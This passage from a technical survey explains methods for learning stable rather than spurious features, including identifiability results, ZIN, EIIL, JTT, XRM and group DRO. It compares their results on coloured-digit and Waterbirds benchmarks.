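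If μ(e) is the same in every source, all the sources have the same distribution, so the source labels carry no information. Every set of directions then looks equally stable, and no amount of data can identify the right one.

A model can still rely on spurious features even when each one's relation to the label varies between clinics. Suppose that brightness and sharpness are both spurious, and that μ is (1, 2) at one clinic, (2, 3) at another and (3, 4) at a third. Each feature's relation to the label changes from clinic to clinic, but sharpness minus brightness equals the label plus noise at all three. A model that relied on this difference could look stable until it was used at a clinic where μ was (3, 1). Adding that clinic to the training data would expose the problem.

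Zhou and colleagues express this requirement with a matrix that collects the differences between sources:

F = Σ (μ(e) − μ(e′))(μ(e) − μ(e′))ᵀ, summed over all pairs of sources.

The rank of F is the number of independent directions in which the sources differ. If the rank is d − k, the sources differ in every spurious direction, and the stable directions are identifiable except in coincidental cases with probability zero. In the example above, the first three clinics give a rank of 1, and the fourth raises it to the required 2.

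The rank is always lower than the number of sources, so this condition requires at least d − k + 1 sources. Eleven clinics could expose at most ten spurious directions, which is few for something as complex as a photograph. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and fewer sources can be enough if the spurious features have additional structure.

### How many examples it takes

The amount of data needed depends on a quantity γ, which measures how far apart the sources are. Roughly, it is the largest gap between sources in the average of any spurious feature, among cases with the same stable features. With m sources, the critical number of examples per source is

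n* ∝ k(d − k) / (mγ²).

It takes k(d − k) numbers to specify k directions among d. With fewer than half of n* examples per source, every method has a substantial error on some problems of this kind. With more than twice n*, some method has an expected squared error of at most a constant times k(d − k)/(nmγ²), where n is the number of examples per source. If the sources are half as far apart, the developer needs four times as many examples from each.

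These rates need stronger assumptions than identifiability does. Even the least exposed spurious direction must vary by an amount comparable to γ. Zhou and colleagues also assume without proof that the estimation problem is well behaved near the right answer.

In their simulations, the task was to pick out the stable features. Increasing diversity by raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correct picks from 20% to 100%, and raising the number of examples from 200 to 2,000 increased it from 70% to 100%. The default setup had 20 features, 4 of them stable, and only four sources, while the rank condition would require 17. But the task was easier than the one in the theorem, because each feature was either stable or spurious and the methods did not have to consider combinations.

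Zhou and colleagues also tested real images, with less clear results. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognize blond hair, and the spurious factor was sex. Worst-group accuracy with IRM was 82% in the "low diversity" setting and 90% in the "high diversity" setting. With ordinary training, which doesn't use source labels, it rose more, from 76% to 89%. The high-diversity setting had a weaker spurious association, which makes the task easier for any method.

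They advise developers to measure how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between sources. If it varies little, finding sources that differ more will usually help more than collecting more examples from similar sources.

### Identifiable but hard to compute

Even when the data are enough to identify the stable directions, finding them may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which an exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate amount of data but takes exponential time. They show that no fast algorithm can come close to the answer if a certain other problem is hard.

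That other problem is to find a hidden combination of a few features that predicts the label, among a great many features that don't. The construction has two steps:

1. Take data from the hard problem and generate a separate sample for each source. Two sources are enough.
2. Add one spurious feature, equal to μ(e) × Y plus noise, with a different μ(e) in each source.

The only stable and predictive direction is the hidden combination, so an algorithm that found it would also solve the original problem.

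The result depends on the assumption that a suitable hard problem exists. Related problems in statistics are widely believed to be hard, but Zhou and colleagues don't derive their assumption from those. They also point out that a simple linear version of the hidden-combination problem can be easy, since correlating each feature with the label reveals the answer.

The construction is also of little use for understanding spurious features in particular. The added feature is easy to detect because its association with the label differs between sources. All the difficulty is in finding what predicts the label, which would be just as hard without a spurious feature. The result therefore shows that learning from several sources can be as hard as ordinary prediction problems, but not that removing a spurious association makes learning harder.

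In simulations with many features that looked almost stable, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. Fast methods can still do well when the problem has helpful structure, such as spurious features whose correlations with the label clearly vary between sources and stable features whose correlations do not.

### Counterfactuals from two extra environments

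Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, prove that one base environment and two others are enough to recover a causal graph and answer counterfactual questions, however many variables there are. If this applied to the clinics, data from three of them could be enough to work out what a photograph would have looked like in different light.

The proof compares environments that have the same causal mechanisms but different noise. Suppose X₁ causes X₂, and each has its own noise term.

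1. For each extra environment, take the slope of the log-probability with respect to X₂ and subtract it from the slope in the base environment. The result is a factor that depends on the mechanism, multiplied by a term that depends only on X₂'s noise.
2. The mechanism is the same everywhere, so dividing one extra environment's result by the other's cancels the factor. This is why the method needs two extra environments.
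3. The ratio depends only on X₂'s noise, so it is independent of X₁. The corresponding ratio for X₁ is not independent of X₂, and this asymmetry reveals which variable is the effect.

A researcher who knows the graph and the mechanisms can recover each case's noise and compute its counterfactuals, as in the earlier example of review length.

But every variable in the causal graph has to be observed. Montagna and Locatello also assume that:

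- no hidden common causes or selection effects link the variables;
- the graph has no cycles;
- the function from the noise terms to the observed variables is invertible;
- the distribution of every noise term changes between environments.

The eye photographs don't meet this theorem's first two data requirements. Lighting, camera wear and eye drops are unobserved, and in Wang and Veitch's framework a hidden common cause links them to the disease. To use the theorem, a developer would have to record the lighting and whatever links it to the disease.

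Montagna and Locatello tested their method only on simulated data, with up to 20 variables and 3,000 examples per environment. They measured how well it recovered the order of causes and effects, but did not check whether its counterfactuals were right. Mistakes in the order ruled out about 10% of the true causal arrows with three variables and about 30% with 20.

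## Coloured digits: inputs and labels alone do not identify the spurious feature

Clinic names can stand in for a record of the spurious factor only while they stay attached to the data. If someone merges the photographs from several clinics and loses the names, the developer has only inputs and labels. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that inputs and labels alone are not enough to tell stable features from spurious ones, however many examples there are.

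### Two explanations for the same images

The example is a version of the coloured-digit test. Each image has a shape (the digit), a colour and a label, each with two possible values. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of images and colour in 85%. Among images with the same label, shape and colour are independent.

Two different processes could have produced these images, each with two sources that contribute half of the images:

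1. **Shape is stable.** A coin toss decides the shape, and the label matches the shape 75% of the time in both sources. The color then matches the label 80% of the time in source 1 and 90% in source 2.
2. **Color is stable.** A coin toss decides the color, and the label matches the color 85% of the time in both sources. The shape then matches the label 80% of the time in source 1 and 70% in source 2.

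For 800 images, the expected counts are:

| What agrees with the label | Probability | All images | If shape is stable (source 1 + source 2) | If color is stable (source 1 + source 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.6375 | 510 | 240 + 270 | 272 + 238 |
| Shape only | 0.1125 | 90 | 60 + 30 | 48 + 42 |
| Color only | 0.2125 | 170 | 80 + 90 | 68 + 102 |
| Neither | 0.0375 | 30 | 20 + 10 | 12 + 18 |

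The two processes produce different data within each source but the same data overall. A developer who knew each image's source could see which feature agreed with the label at a constant rate across sources. Without that information, both processes fit the data perfectly.

The most accurate rule for the merged images predicts the label from colour and is right 85% of the time. It will keep working if colour is stable, but if shape is stable instead, its accuracy will fall to 10% in a new source where colour agrees with the label in only 10% of images.

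No way of combining the two features avoids the problem. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) considers the images in which the stable feature agrees with the label and the spurious one does not. If shape is stable, these include images with shape 1 and colour 0, and their label is 1. If colour is stable, the same images have the label 0. Any prediction for such an image is therefore right under one process and wrong under the other, so a classifier's accuracies on this group under the two processes add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or lower.

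### The same example for counterfactual invariance

Lin and colleagues call a feature invariant if it directly causes the label, which is different from counterfactual invariance. By their definition, a damaged blood vessel in an eye photograph would not be an invariant feature, because the disease causes the damage. But a predictor that relied on the vessel could still be counterfactually invariant to the lighting.

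A small change makes the example fit the other definition. Suppose the label influences the shape, which agrees with it 75% of the time, while an unrecorded factor Z determines only the color. Selection has made Z agree with the label in 85% of the images. In a rival model, the label influences the color and Z determines the shape, but shape and color each agree with the label as often as before. Both models give the probabilities in the table.

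In the first model, X(z) is the same digit in another colour, so a predictor is counterfactually invariant if and only if it uses only shape. In the rival model, an invariant predictor must use only colour. A predictor that is invariant in both models must therefore ignore the image. Including Z in the dataset would show which model is correct, because Z would match the colour in the first model and the shape in the rival.

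### What the theorem rules out

Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends the example to any distribution of inputs and labels that comes from several sources, with some invariant and some spurious features. There is always another process that produces the same distribution but has different invariant features, at least one of which was spurious in the original process.

The proof builds the other process one variable at a time. For the digits, starting from the process in which shape is stable, it would go as follows:

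1. Draw the color, with the same frequencies as in the data.
2. Use a random number to choose the label, so that each label has the right probability given the color.
3. Use a second random number to choose the shape, so that each shape has the right probability given the color and the label.

The result matches the original data exactly, but now color causes the label.

The theorem shows that no method can find the invariant features from inputs and labels alone for every process that could have produced them, even with more data or computing power. The alternative process may still be implausible. A developer usually has good reason to think, for example, that a bird's body determines its species and the background does not, but this knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the inputs and labels. A method can also work on many data sets if its assumptions are usually true. The proof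 matches only the merged data, whereas the example also divides them into sources.

### Inferring the sources from a model's mistakes

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose a method (EIIL) that replaces missing source labels with inferred ones. It has three steps:

1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way.
2. Divide the training examples into two groups so that the reference model violates invariance as much as possible. Each example gets a probability of belonging to each group, and the method adjusts these probabilities to maximize the penalty from invariant risk minimization (IRM).
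3. Train a new model with an invariance method, treating the two groups as sources.

Trained on the 800 images, the reference model would rely on color. One division that maximizes the violation separates the 680 images whose color agrees with the label from the 120 whose color does not. The relationship between color and label is then reversed between the two groups, while shape agrees with the label in 75% of each (510 of 680 and 90 of 120). The new model therefore discards color and keeps shape.

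But the method would do the same if colour were the stable feature, because the 800 images would be the same. It assumes that whatever the reference model relies on is spurious.

Even when that assumption holds, there is more than one best division. Putting all images with one label in one group and the rest in the other would violate invariance just as much. It would also make shape look unstable, so the new model would have nothing to learn from. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that several divisions can be equally good by their measure.

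Creager and colleagues also tested how much the reference model matters, using digits whose colour agreed with the label in 85% of training images on average. They varied the label noise (the share of labels that disagree with the shape). With more than 20% noise, their method matched or beat IRM with the real sources. With less than 10%, shape was more predictive than colour, so the reference model learned shape and the method failed. When they replaced the reference model with a hand-coded rule that used only colour, the method did well at every noise level.

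The assumption does hold in some realistic data. Creager and colleagues report gains on bird photographs, and also on census records in which race and sex predicted income one way during training and the opposite way at test time. On the census test data, their method reached 79% accuracy, compared with 31% for ordinary training. In detecting toxic online comments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 62% to 67%, though the researchers still used validation data with group labels to tune all methods in that experiment.

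### Learning from a biased network's failures

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images of digits in ten colours. Each digit appeared in its own colour in 99% of the training images, but colour and digit were unrelated in the test images. A network trained to recognize the digit was right 50% of the time, compared with 96% after training on images without the association. A network trained to recognize the colour was right almost 100% of the time. Nam and colleagues conclude that an association does harm only when the spurious feature is easier to learn than the intended one. In that case, networks learn the spurious feature first.

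Their method, LfF, trains two networks at the same time. The first is meant to be biased. Its loss is

(1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each example's influence on training by p^q. The network therefore concentrates on examples it already gets right, which early in training are those that fit the easy feature.

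The second network gives each example the weight

W = (biased network's loss) / (biased network's loss + second network's loss).

Suppose the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 95% and the second network gives it 60%. The example's weight is then 0.09. If the probabilities are instead 5% and 40%, the weight is 0.77. The second network thus learns mainly from the examples that the biased network gets wrong.

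In Nam and colleagues' experiments, when color matched the digit in 99.5% of training images, LfF raised accuracy from 35% to 63% on test images whose color was unrelated to the digit. A method that used a record of the colors reached 60%. LfF relies on the assumption that the spurious feature is the easier one to learn.

### Testing both methods on both kinds of data

Lin and colleagues tested these assumptions with two data sets, one built by each process in the table. In the test data, the spurious feature agreed with the label in only 10% of images.

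| Training method | Test accuracy if shape is stable | Test accuracy if color is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the true source labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the stable feature only | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL matches IRM when shape is the stable feature but fails when colour is. A model that used only shape would be 75% accurate on the first test and 10% accurate on the second, so EIIL seems to have learned mostly shape both times. The training data were statistically identical in the two cases, so EIIL could not have learned a different feature in each. Only IRM did well on both tests, because only IRM had the source labels.

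The result for LfF is harder to explain. Color is probably easier to learn than shape, so LfF's assumption should hold when shape is stable, yet it did little better than ordinary training. The label noise may be responsible. In Nam and colleagues' test, the digit always determined the label, whereas here a quarter of the labels disagree with the shape. Some of the images that the biased network gets wrong therefore have labels that disagree with shape as well as color.

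### Adding an auxiliary variable

Lin and colleagues address this problem by using additional information about each example, such as the time or place of collection. This auxiliary variable, A, does not have to be a source label, and the method does not require knowing the boundaries between sources in advance.

Their method, ZIN, learns a function ρ(A) that assigns examples to a chosen number of groups. At the same time, it trains a model to minimize

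loss + λ × Σₖ (loss of the shared predictor in group k − loss of the best predictor for group k).

The sum is the invariance penalty. It is zero if one predictor is best for every group. Training adjusts the model to make the penalty small, and adjusts ρ to divide the examples so that the penalty is as large as possible. Unlike EIIL, ZIN can divide the examples only according to A.

Write H(Y | B) for the lowest average loss with which any predictor could predict the label from B. Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the invariant features if A meets two conditions:

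1. **A preserves the invariant features.** For every division ρ, H(Y | invariant features, ρ(A)) = H(Y | invariant features). Once the invariant features are known, A gives no further information about the label.
2. **A exposes the spurious features.** For each spurious feature S, some division ρ makes H(Y | S, ρ(A)) lower than H(Y | S) by at least a fixed amount. The relation between S and the label must therefore differ between groups.

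The proof also assumes that the model is flexible enough, that every feature adds some information about the label, and that the penalty for a spurious feature does not vanish when the model uses other features too. Under similar assumptions, the two conditions are also necessary for ZIN, though not necessarily for other methods. If A violates the first, ZIN discards some invariant features, and if it violates the second, ZIN keeps some spurious ones. The proofs cover selecting features from a list and, with a few changes, features that have been mixed linearly, but not a deep network that has to extract features from an image.

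The second condition resembles Zhou and colleagues' requirement that sources differ in every spurious direction. The first is harder to check because it depends on the causal graph. A cannot be a direct cause or effect of the label, and any connection between them must run through the invariant features. The label itself fails this condition, and so does any division that can use each example's input and label freely, including EIIL's. ZIN's guarantee therefore does not extend to EIIL.

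A simulation shows what happens when A violates each condition. Every example had two map coordinates, and the spurious association varied only along the second. Lin and colleagues measured accuracy in the worst of four test sources:

| Auxiliary variable | Preserves invariant features? | Exposes spurious features? | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | Yes | Yes | 77.3% |
| Second coordinate | Yes | Yes | 77.2% |
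| First coordinate | Yes | No | 16.8% |
| The input | No | Yes | 26.0% |
| The input and the label | No | Yes | 58.9% |

Ordinary training scored 16.6%, so the first coordinate was practically useless.

The gains on real data are smaller but substantial. One task was to predict house prices relative to those of other houses built in the same year. The training houses were built between 1900 and 1950, and the test houses between 1950 and 2000. With the year of construction as A, the squared error in the worst test period was 0.48, compared with 0.67 for ordinary training and 1.39 for EIIL.

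Another task was recognizing smiles in photographs where smiling was associated with gender. With one auxiliary annotation, ZIN's worst accuracy was no better than the 48% from ordinary training. With seven, including youth and eyeglasses, it rose to 67%, while IRM reached 75% using recorded gender. One of the seven was high cheekbones, which annotators may notice more often in people who are smiling. If so, that annotation violates the first condition, although the results still improved.

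In a third task, models trained on satellite data from other continents classified land in Africa. Ordinary training reached 58% accuracy, while ZIN reached 66% with location as A and 62% with climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower result with climate to the information it gives about the type of land, which violates the first condition. EIIL reached 65% without any auxiliary variable, probably because its reference model happened to rely on spurious features.

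### Finding the auxiliary variable in the input

A developer may have no such variable, or may not know the causal graph well enough to choose one. *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) looks for A in the input itself. Suppose each coloured digit also had a border that revealed its source but was unrelated to the label. Dividing the images by border would show whether colour or shape had the unstable relation to the label.

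Their method, TIVA, searches for parts of the input that are independent of the label. The argument that such a part preserves the invariant features has two steps:

1. If a variable is independent of the label, it cannot be an effect of the label. This step assumes faithfulness (no exact cancellation).
2. In a causal graph without hidden complications, any variable that is not an effect of the label is independent of it once the label's direct causes are known. These direct causes are the invariant features.

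Independence from the label is much easier to check than ZIN's first condition because it involves only recorded quantities. This does not contradict Theorem 1, since faithfulness is an extra assumption that cannot be confirmed from inputs and labels. The input must also contain a suitable part that exposes every spurious feature. The coloured digits have no border, so TIVA could not distinguish the two processes.

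TIVA did slightly better than ZIN on the land task (68%) and on house prices (0.43). On the smile task, one version of TIVA had a worst accuracy of 60%, but the other had only 46%, which is below ordinary training. TIVA also did poorly when the sources were similar. In one simulation, the spurious feature agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in one period and 90% in the other. Both versions of TIVA had worst accuracies of about 35%, compared with 65% for ZIN, which used the time of each example.

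More recent work still needs an assumption or additional information. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) assumes that some representation of the input has the same relation to the label in every environment. This would not settle the digit example, because such a representation exists under both processes, shape in one and colour in the other. The paper's performance guarantees do not depend on that assumption.

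### Edits that keep the label

Alavi adds information in another form, by editing the inputs. A developer who knows that recolouring a digit leaves its label correct can train on randomly recoloured images. This removes the association between colour and label, so the data no longer fit both processes.

Real images may have several spurious features, and the available edits may change only some of them. Alavi analyses this case in a simple model where all features are independent given the label. Each feature has a strength of log(u / (1 − u)), where u is how often it agrees with the label in training. The classifier adds the strengths of features that point to one label and subtracts those of features that point to the other. Editing a feature at random during training reduces its strength to zero.

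Suppose the stable feature agrees with the label 80% of the time and three spurious ones agree 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. Their strengths are 1.39, 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41. Consider an image in which only the second spurious feature is misleading. The classifier gets it right, because 1.39 + 2.94 + 0.41 is more than 1.99. If the developer edits away the first spurious feature, which had been compensating for the second, the classifier gets the image wrong, because 1.39 + 0.41 is less than 1.99. Editing away the first two spurious features fixes every group in which only spurious features are misleading. The third does not need an edit, since 1.39 is more than 0.41.

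Edits can also accidentally reverse the stable feature. In this example, with the first two features edited away, the classifier would still get every group right as long as fewer than a third of the edits did this. But this tolerance can disappear if the training data contain no noise. In a simulation with 1,000 noiseless examples, a single such edit eventually reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

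Alavi also tested edits on images that combined a car with a background and another object, both of which were associated with the type of car. Worst-group accuracy was 20% with ordinary training, 25% with EIIL and 94% with edits that replaced the background and the object. These edits were exact because Alavi had stored each image in layers, which amounts to recording the spurious features. Edits by an image generator beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than exact edits.

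In the automated version of the method, a language model classifies a suspected feature as either a property of the object or part of its context, and the method edits only context. The model's general knowledge supplies information missing from the inputs and labels. For the coloured digits, a language model would presumably classify colour as context, which would be right under the first process but wrong under the second.

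## Birds on land and water: guessing the groups from a model's errors

As we saw with the colored digits, inputs and labels alone do not identify the spurious feature, yet some methods that use little else do well on photographs. Researchers most often test such methods on Waterbirds, a set of images that a model must classify as waterbirds or landbirds. The spurious factor is the background, and the methods differ in how much information about it they use.

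### Cut-out birds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the images from two existing collections. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of water (an ocean or a natural lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, about 95% of each kind appear on the matching background:

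| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The problem is anti-causal, since the type of bird determines what is in the picture. A rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of these images correctly but gets all 56 waterbirds on land wrong.

In both the test set and the validation set, half of the birds of each kind are on land and half are on water. Developers use the validation set, about 1,200 images, to choose settings such as the length of training. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports 133 waterbirds on land in the validation set, more than twice as many as in the training set.

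Most studies start from ResNet-50, an image-recognition network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Sagawa and colleagues trained it in the ordinary way until it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy, with the groups weighted as in the training data, was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

### Background labels for every training image

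Sagawa and colleagues' own method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimizes the loss in whichever group has the highest loss. It keeps a weight for each of the four groups and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a training example and raise its group's weight, by more if the model's loss on the example is high.
2. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the model on the example, in proportion to its group's weight.

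Training to reduce the worst group's loss did not work well at first, because a large network can fit every training image, which leaves no group with a high loss to correct. Worst-group accuracy was 76.9% with standard settings. It rose to 86.0% when the researchers stopped training early and to 84.6% when they strongly penalized large weights. Under the same two restrictions, worst-group accuracy with ordinary training fell to 6.7% and 21.3%, because a model that cannot fit every image lowers its average loss most by fitting the common groups at the expense of the rare ones.

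Small groups also have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a setting. If C is 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the smaller group. With all these settings tuned, group DRO reached 91.4%, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training and 88.0% for drawing from each group equally often.

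Group DRO does not use a causal graph. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, derive their method from one that is much like the anti-causal graph for product reviews. The method has three steps:

1. Give each training image the weight P(Y) × P(Z) / P(Y, Z), where Y is the type of bird and Z the background.
2. Minimize the weighted loss plus a penalty, the squared maximum mean discrepancy between the network's internal features for land images and for water images, with the same weights.
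3. To choose settings, discard every model whose penalty on held-out data is significantly above zero, then take the most accurate of the rest.

With the counts above, each waterbird on land would get a weight of 14.7 and each landbird on land a weight of 0.78. These weights make bird and background independent, so a perfectly accurate model can satisfy the marginal penalty, as with the rebalanced product reviews. Makar and colleagues suspect that the conditional penalty is unstable in small batches.

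They tested the method on their own gull and warbler images and on chest X-rays, where the spurious factor was sex. In the X-ray training data, 90% of the women but only 10% of the men had pneumonia. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, in test data where half of each sex had the disease:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
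| Ordinary training | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.69 |
| Marginal penalty without weights | 0.70 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.71 |
| Weights and marginal penalty | 0.75 |

Makar and colleagues also used this kind of score for their bird images, so those results cannot be compared with worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds. They acknowledge that a developer has to know the shortcut in advance.

### A small labeled set

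Ordinary training teaches a network more about birds than its predictions suggest. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different associations, then tested them on the usual images and on birds against plain gray:

| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, usual images | Worst-group accuracy, gray background |
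|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network trained without any mismatched images recognized birds about as well as the others when the background was removed. Pretraining probably helped, but Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results in networks without pretraining, except when the spurious feature was both perfectly reliable and much simpler than the stable one.

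They conclude that the fault lies mostly in the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction. Their remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), replaces only that layer:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer.
3. Take equally many validation images from each of the four groups.
4. Fit a new last layer to these images, with a penalty that encourages it to ignore most features. Repeat this with ten random selections and average the results.

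The smallest validation groups have 133 images, so each selection has only about 530 images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly higher than with group DRO.

The method fails if the network has not kept the features it needs. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and reports better results from fitting the new classifier to features from every layer. Retraining also requires some mismatched images, even if the original training set had none.

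### Labels only for choosing settings

*Just Train Twice* (JTT), by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), uses a network's mistakes in place of background labels:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies.
3. Train a new network on all the images, with the misclassified ones repeated many times.

Worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training. The misclassified images included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%).

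However, Liu and colleagues' figures imply that about half of the mistakes were waterbirds on *water*, where bird and background match. The first network often got these wrong because waterbirds of any kind are fairly rare. Leaving these images out lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. Replacing each misclassified image with a random one from the same group gave 86%, almost the same as the original method. The method therefore seems to work by changing how common each group is rather than by finding especially informative images.

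Neither stage of training uses background labels, but the developer has to decide when to stop the first stage and how often to repeat its mistakes. Liu and colleagues made these choices by measuring worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires a background label for each validation image. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, the gains disappeared, both for JTT and for two methods that they compared it with:

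| Method | Settings chosen by worst-group accuracy | Settings chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% |
| Minimizing the loss on the hardest examples (CVaR DRO) | 75.9% | 62.0% |

JTT needs only a few labels. It still reached 86.9% with a tenth of the validation set (119 images), but fell to 76.0% with half that number, probably because the smallest groups then had only six or seven images each.

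Kirichenko and colleagues observe that nearly all methods in this literature use group labels to choose settings, even those that do not train on them. They argue that a developer who has such labels should also train the model on them, as DFR does.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes its method as requiring no "training-group labels". The method measures how much closer each image's features are to the average for its own class than to the average for the other class, splits the training set at the median of this difference, and treats the halves as two sources. The researchers then use validation images with background labels to fit a new last layer for each saved version of the network and to choose the best version. The description is accurate, but a developer without any background labels could not use the method.

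Guessed labels can be a poor substitute for true ones when choosing a model by its validation score. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that, on a medical data set called Follicles, the true labels of the spurious factor led to the model that generalized best, although the link between validation and test scores was fragile. With labels from an automated tool, choosing by validation score was about as good as choosing at random.

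Even without group labels, overall accuracy on the Waterbirds validation set can show that a model relies on the background, because a rule that uses only the background is right for 95% of training images but only half of validation images. Sagawa and colleagues stress that developers normally set aside a random part of their data for validation. A random sample of 1,200 images would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land, so estimates of worst-group accuracy would be noisy.

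### No background labels

Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, set out to remove the labels from validation as well. Their method, cross-risk minimization (XRM), has five steps:

1. Divide the training images at random into two halves and train one network on each. Every image is then new to one of the two networks, which cannot have memorized it.
2. During training, let each network predict the labels of the images it does not train on. If it is confident, replace the label with its prediction. With two classes and a confidence of p, the chance of replacement is 2p − 1, or 80% if p is 0.9.
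3. Choose the settings under which the most labels end up changed.
4. Put an image in the "mistake" group if either network gets its original label wrong, and do this for the validation images too.
5. Run group DRO with these groups in place of the backgrounds.

Step 2 is meant to make the networks worse. If both rely on the background, each will confidently label a waterbird on land as a landbird, and the other network will then train on that label. Over time, the labels describe the background instead of the bird. On Waterbirds, almost all the changed labels were in the two mismatched groups.

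Group DRO reached 88.1% accuracy with the XRM groups and 86.5% with the true backgrounds. But the XRM groups did worse than the true backgrounds with two simpler training methods. Accuracy was 82.0% against 87.3% when the researchers reweighted the groups, and 77.7% against 87.1% when they discarded images until the groups were equal in size.

XRM can also suggest spurious factors that nobody has named. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs without background labels, the networks did well on planes in blue skies and deer in green landscapes, and made mistakes on less typical pictures. A person still has to look at the two groups and recognize what separates them.

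A recent method replaces the missing images instead of repeating the existing ones. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, proceed as follows:

1. Within each class, cluster the training images by their features in a pretrained network.
2. Fine-tune an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to produce images from any chosen class and cluster.
3. Generate as many new images as there are real ones, mostly from the small clusters, and train a classifier on both.
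4. Generate a second set with equally many images from each cluster (after merging near-duplicates), and use it to retrain the last layer.

This gave 89.5% without labels in either training or validation, compared with 73.2% for ordinary training.

Two other methods from 2026 work under different constraints. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) leaves the trained network unchanged and intervenes only at prediction time. This raised the worst-group accuracy of a smaller network, ResNet-18, from 45.9% to 63.8%. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) starts from CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained on images paired with text, and adds a training stage that makes their features less sensitive to backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy stayed above 90% even when every training image had a matching background. This method needs no labels for individual images, but the developer must already know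 that the background is the spurious factor.

### Where the benchmark stands

The table gives each study's own result for ordinary training where available, because this baseline varies by more than ten points even between studies that use ResNet-50.

| Method | Study | Use of background labels | Ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Sagawa and colleagues | All training and validation images | 63.7% | 91.4% |
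| Last-layer retraining | Kirichenko and colleagues | Validation images, for the last layer and settings | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Liu and colleagues | Validation images, for settings | 72.6% | 86.7% |
| XRM, then group DRO | Pezeshki and colleagues | None | 66.4% | 88.1% |
| Clusters and generated images | Luo and colleagues | None | 73.2% | 89.5% |
| Intervention at prediction time, ResNet-18 | *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* | None | 45.9% | 63.8% |
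| Background-insensitive features, CLIP or SigLIP 2 | *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* | None for individual images | – | Above 90% |

The first three results are from 2019–2022, but the 92.9% from last-layer retraining is still the highest Waterbirds score in Luo and colleagues' 2026 comparison. There is little left to gain with this kind of network, because Kirichenko and colleagues got 91.9% from ordinary training on balanced data, where the background doesn't help predict the bird type, and the best label-free method in the comparison is within three points of that. Pezeshki and colleagues already list an earlier label-free method, BAM, at 89.1%, so progress without labels has also been slow lately.

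### Why mistakes can reveal the background

Just Train Twice and XRM use the inputs, the labels, and the assumption behind Learning from Failure that a network learns the spurious feature first. If it does, most of its mistakes will be on images where that feature is misleading.

Waterbirds suits this assumption well. A forest or an ocean fills most of the picture and is probably easier to learn than the difference between a gull and a crow. The labels also contain little noise because they come from the bird's species, though a few are wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes tests on a corrected version. The colored digits had much noisier labels, which made a network's mistakes less informative.

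The same images and labels could also come from a problem where the assumption is false. Suppose the labels were meant to record habitat, 5% of them were wrong, and whoever assembled the images chose birds to match the labels. A good model would then have to rely on the background, but Just Train Twice would push it toward relying on the bird.

Pezeshki and colleagues ran a test of this kind with colored digits. In each version, one feature stayed as reliable in the test data as in the training data, while the other agreed with the label in only 10% of test images:

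| Stable feature | Agreement with label in training (stable, spurious) | Ordinary training | XRM, then group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75%, 85% | 37% | 71% |
| Shape | 85%, 75% | 67% | 82% |
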